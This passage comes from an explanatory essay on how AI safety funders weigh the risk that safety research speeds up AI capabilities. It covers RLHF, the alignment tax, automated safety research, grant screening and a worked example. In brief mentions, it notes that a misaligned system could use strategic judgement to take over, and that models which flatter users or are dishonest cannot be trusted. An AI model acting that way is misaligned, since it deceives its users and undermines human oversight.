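But OpenAI's remedy was another round of RLHF, this time to make the model more harmless. Both rounds were applied work, so a funder who avoided all applied work would have missed the useful one. It can also be hard to tell whether a project would mainly improve safety or make a better product. Guest and colleagues list honesty among the promising topics because an honest system would be easier to catch doing something dangerous, but they admit that some honesty research would mainly help chatbots answer everyday questions correctly, which customers would pay for. Some of the paper's expert reviewers disagreed with its examples.

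The opposite response is to fund narrow applied work, on the grounds that general insights spread furthest. This was partly why Coefficient Giving chose tools for particular tasks over fundamental improvements to models. Some evidence supports the concern. Guest and colleagues mention a 2023 study of how to make AI models handle longer inputs, whose designers said they could not have done it without inspiration from interpretability research. The sort of tool Coefficient Giving wanted, such as one that traces quotations to their original source, seems much less likely to inspire a new kind of model.

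However, narrow techniques can turn out to be general. Telling a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers, but it worked on many kinds of problems and helped lead to the reasoning models that OpenAI and others later trained. Narrow tools are also easier to sell than theories, so a funder who moves toward them may reduce the spread of ideas while increasing the revenue that pays for bigger models.

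Christiano argued that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up AI. This supports largely ignoring spillover, though he didn't go quite that far. The relative sums also support it, since even $1 billion is at most 0.5% of what Habryka thought companies and investors had put into AI in 2023. Looking for spillover also takes staff time and may scare off good applicants.

This is a good argument about the average project, but a funder has to worry about exceptions such as RLHF. People who make the argument can also contradict themselves. To win a grant, they say that companies have neglected a problem on which a small team could make rapid progress. When someone raises spillover, they say that companies have so much money and talent that they must already have found all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true if solving the problem would help safety and do nothing for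 capabilities, but the funder needs to know whether that is the case.

AE Studio prefers to look for methods that improve both safety and capability. It expects companies to build more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, so it wants companies to need safe methods in order to compete, which would make the alignment tax negative. It compares early public support for such methods to support for solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30, so few people still need a moral reason to buy it. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to possible projects, makes a similar case to individual researchers, arguing that working on both safety and capability makes it easier to get safety methods into leading models.

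Critics replied that the tax looks negative only because AE Studio compares safer models with a basic model. Suppose a basic model scores 100 for usefulness. Training it to be both helpful and harmless raises the score to 110, while training it only to be helpful raises it to 112. Safety seems to add 10 points to the basic model, but the safer model scores 2 points less than the helpful-only model a careless company could build. Refusing harmful requests is a tax of this kind, because some customers would pay for a model that didn't refuse.

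AE Studio answered that it was mainly interested in methods whose safety benefits are inseparable from their capability gains. It hopes, for example, to build systems that consider other people's interests as part of how they reason. In that case, the model that scores 112 wouldn't exist. But AE Studio calls the idea speculative, and its evidence so far is limited. It cited OpenAI's o1 as proof that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability. A reader pointed out that OpenAI's public documents didn't confirm that it had trained o1 this way.

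### Speeding up selected capabilities on purpose

In 2026 safety researchers debated a bolder idea, deliberately speeding up some capabilities that alignment research needs. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, and Julian Stastny want AI to be able to take over safety research before it reaches more dangerous milestones. To do that, it would have to be broadly aligned and good at both AI research and messy conceptual questions. They think handing the work to less capable systems would be safer, so they want these skills to arrive early, without much progress in anything else. They accept that some general speed-up may be unavoidable.

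Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, suggested improving AI systems' strategic judgement. A system with good judgement might realise that it wasn't good enough at alignment to build its successors safely, and help people arrange a pause. Dai warned that a misaligned system could use the same judgement to take over. Another project, at Redwood Research, aims to improve how models reason about questions with no answer key, such as those in philosophy.

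A critic of these proposals made two main objections. The first was that the same weaknesses hold back alignment research and capabilities research, so fixing them would help both. AI systems are unreliable whenever nobody can check the answer, which makes them worse at designing a better model and at working out how to control one. The second was that skill may not be the main obstacle. If a model flatters its users and is sometimes dishonest, people can't hand their safety research to it, however good it is at philosophy. The critic expected models to gain the skill anyway as they grew, and thought it better to work on making them trustworthy.

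An invented example shows how the objections fit together. Suppose a project brings automated safety research forward by 30 days and dangerous AI forward by ten. AI systems then have 20 more days to work on safety before the danger arrives, but human researchers have ten fewer. If $k$ is the value of a day of automated safety research, measured in days of work by the human field, the project's value is

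$$20k - 10$$

The project is worthwhile if $k$ is above 0.5. If people can't trust the automated research, $k$ is close to zero and the project loses ten days. If the same weaknesses hold back safety and capabilities equally, both dates move by 30 days, so the AI systems gain no time and the human researchers lose 30 days.

The days people lose matter most for work that can't be hurried, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how much computing power a country is using. The critic doubted that more persuasive AI would help the campaigners, because the companies would have the best models and could use them to argue against a pause.

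The critic didn't claim to be certain the proposals would do harm, and said that examples of a narrow skill improving without a general method behind it would be persuasive. A funder could look for such examples before paying for a large project. For instance, researchers could improve a small model's philosophical reasoning, then test whether it also got better at designing machine learning experiments. A large gain in both would support the critic's concern. A gain only in philosophy would be encouraging, though a bigger model might still behave differently.

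### The costs of screening, measurement and secrecy

All four responses depend on guesses about particular projects, and a funder can try to improve those guesses. Guest and colleagues suggest asking applicants to explain in detail why their project reduces risk. Outside experts could then criticise the explanation, sometimes in a formal exercise meant to find all its flaws.

Such reviews take time that grantmakers say they don't have. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving employee says the organisation closed a call for proposals so that staff could look for people to fill important gaps instead. It has also sped up approvals, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians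 into AI safety. A grantmaker could ask a few questions about spillover in that time, but could hardly organise an expert panel.

Automatic screening takes less work. Coefficient Giving uses it in Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for people to start new safety organisations, to remove proposals that aren't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. But a project can be directly related to those risks and still make AI more capable. Guest and colleagues also warn that people who want to work on capabilities may describe their research as safety to get a grant, and no filter based on stated purpose would catch them.

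A screen can also be too broad, as critics said of the NIH's suspension of tuberculosis grants. Dangerous projects in biology are so rare that even careful reviewers will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers notice 80% of the projects with serious spillover and wrongly flag 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would get these results:

| Proposals with serious spillover | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
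|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 4 |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 60 |

Medicine is like the first row, where about six out of seven flags are mistakes. Nobody knows the figure for alignment, but if spillover is common there, most flags will be right. Even then, a funder who refused every flagged project would lose 240 with real spillover, many of which might still do more good than harm. If a project might speed up AI by only a few days, a flag is better used as a reason to compare the speed-up with the safety benefit than as a reason to refuse the project.

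Measuring a method's effect on capability would give reviewers firmer evidence than opinion. Researchers on many of these projects already test models before and after a change, so the extra tests might not cost much. For methods that look inside a model, Open Philanthropy has already asked applicants to compare their results with the best ordinary alternative, such as a good prompt. But measurements come after the funder has spent some of the money, and they can't be made for a theory that nobody has applied yet. Publishing them would also show capabilities researchers which methods make models more capable. If researchers expected to lose funding over a large gain, they might choose tests that wouldn't reveal one.

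Paying in stages would help with the timing. UK AISI normally pays its Alignment Project grants monthly, after researchers report on their milestones. A funder could use the same arrangement to pay for a small version of a method first, then decide whether to fund the large version after seeing the capability results.

Restricted sharing, in which only people who work on safeguards hear of a finding, happens after the research has succeeded. Guest and colleagues noted in 2023 that the UK institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had both shown interest in helping people share information this way. But many of the people best placed to use a safeguard work for companies that build leading models. A finding shared with them may reach the engineers most able to use it to make models more capable, while independent researchers who could have found its mistakes never see it. Findings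 can also leak easily, because a vague description of a method may be enough for somebody to reproduce it.

A funder might keep a new training method private, but a test of whether models flatter users does little good unless companies know about it. Coefficient Giving wanted the evaluations from its forecasting and reasoning call posted on public websites, with new models added as they came out, so that developers would compete to do well. That could make the models more honest, or it could produce the benchmark-climbing that worried Coefficient Giving. The critic of deliberate acceleration suggested that researchers should at least decide before they start how to handle dangerous findings, and publish that policy.

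### One proposal judged four ways

Suppose a university team asks for $600,000 to work on overconfidence, which became much worse in GPT-4 after RLHF. Half the money is for applied research, to build a tool that makes a chatbot say accurately how sure it is. The other half is for basic research into why training on human preferences makes models overconfident.

In the table, each half's score is $V = b - r\,d$ with $r = 1$, or days of safety progress minus days of speed-up. The numbers are invented to match what a supporter of each response might believe.

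| The funder's response to spillover | Tool | Study | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid improving products | 4 − 6 = −2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Fund the study |
| Avoid general insights | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 6 = −3 | Fund the tool |
| Largely ignore spillover | 4 − 0 = 4 | 3 − 0 = 3 | Fund both |
| Seek methods that companies will adopt | 10 − 6 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Fund both |

These funders share the same values and formula, but they disagree about what would happen. With only $300,000 to spend, three of them would choose the tool, each for a different reason. Actual funders might like the tool too. Coefficient Giving listed calibration among the topics it wanted to support, and a tool that a company could use would have fitted UK AISI's wish for actionable results.

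The disagreement about the study is hard to settle in advance because it depends on who would use an explanation that nobody has found yet. As a condition of the grant, the funder could require the team to agree beforehand on who will see the results. The team could then delay publishing the explanation if it turned out to help train stronger models, or publish at once if it concerned only overconfidence.

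The disagreement about the tool is easier to resolve, because it depends largely on whether customers care about overconfidence. Coefficient Giving expects companies to correct glaring errors on their own but to leave subtler ones that don't hurt sales. If overconfidence is one of the subtler errors, the tool won't bring in much revenue and companies will have little reason to adopt it, so the estimates of a six-day speed-up and ten days of safety progress are both too high. The funder who worries about products and the funder who hopes for adoption might then both score the tool at 4 − 1 = 3. If customers do care about overconfidence, both original estimates become more plausible, but a company would probably build the tool without the grant, so the $300,000 would make little difference to safety or to the speed of AI.
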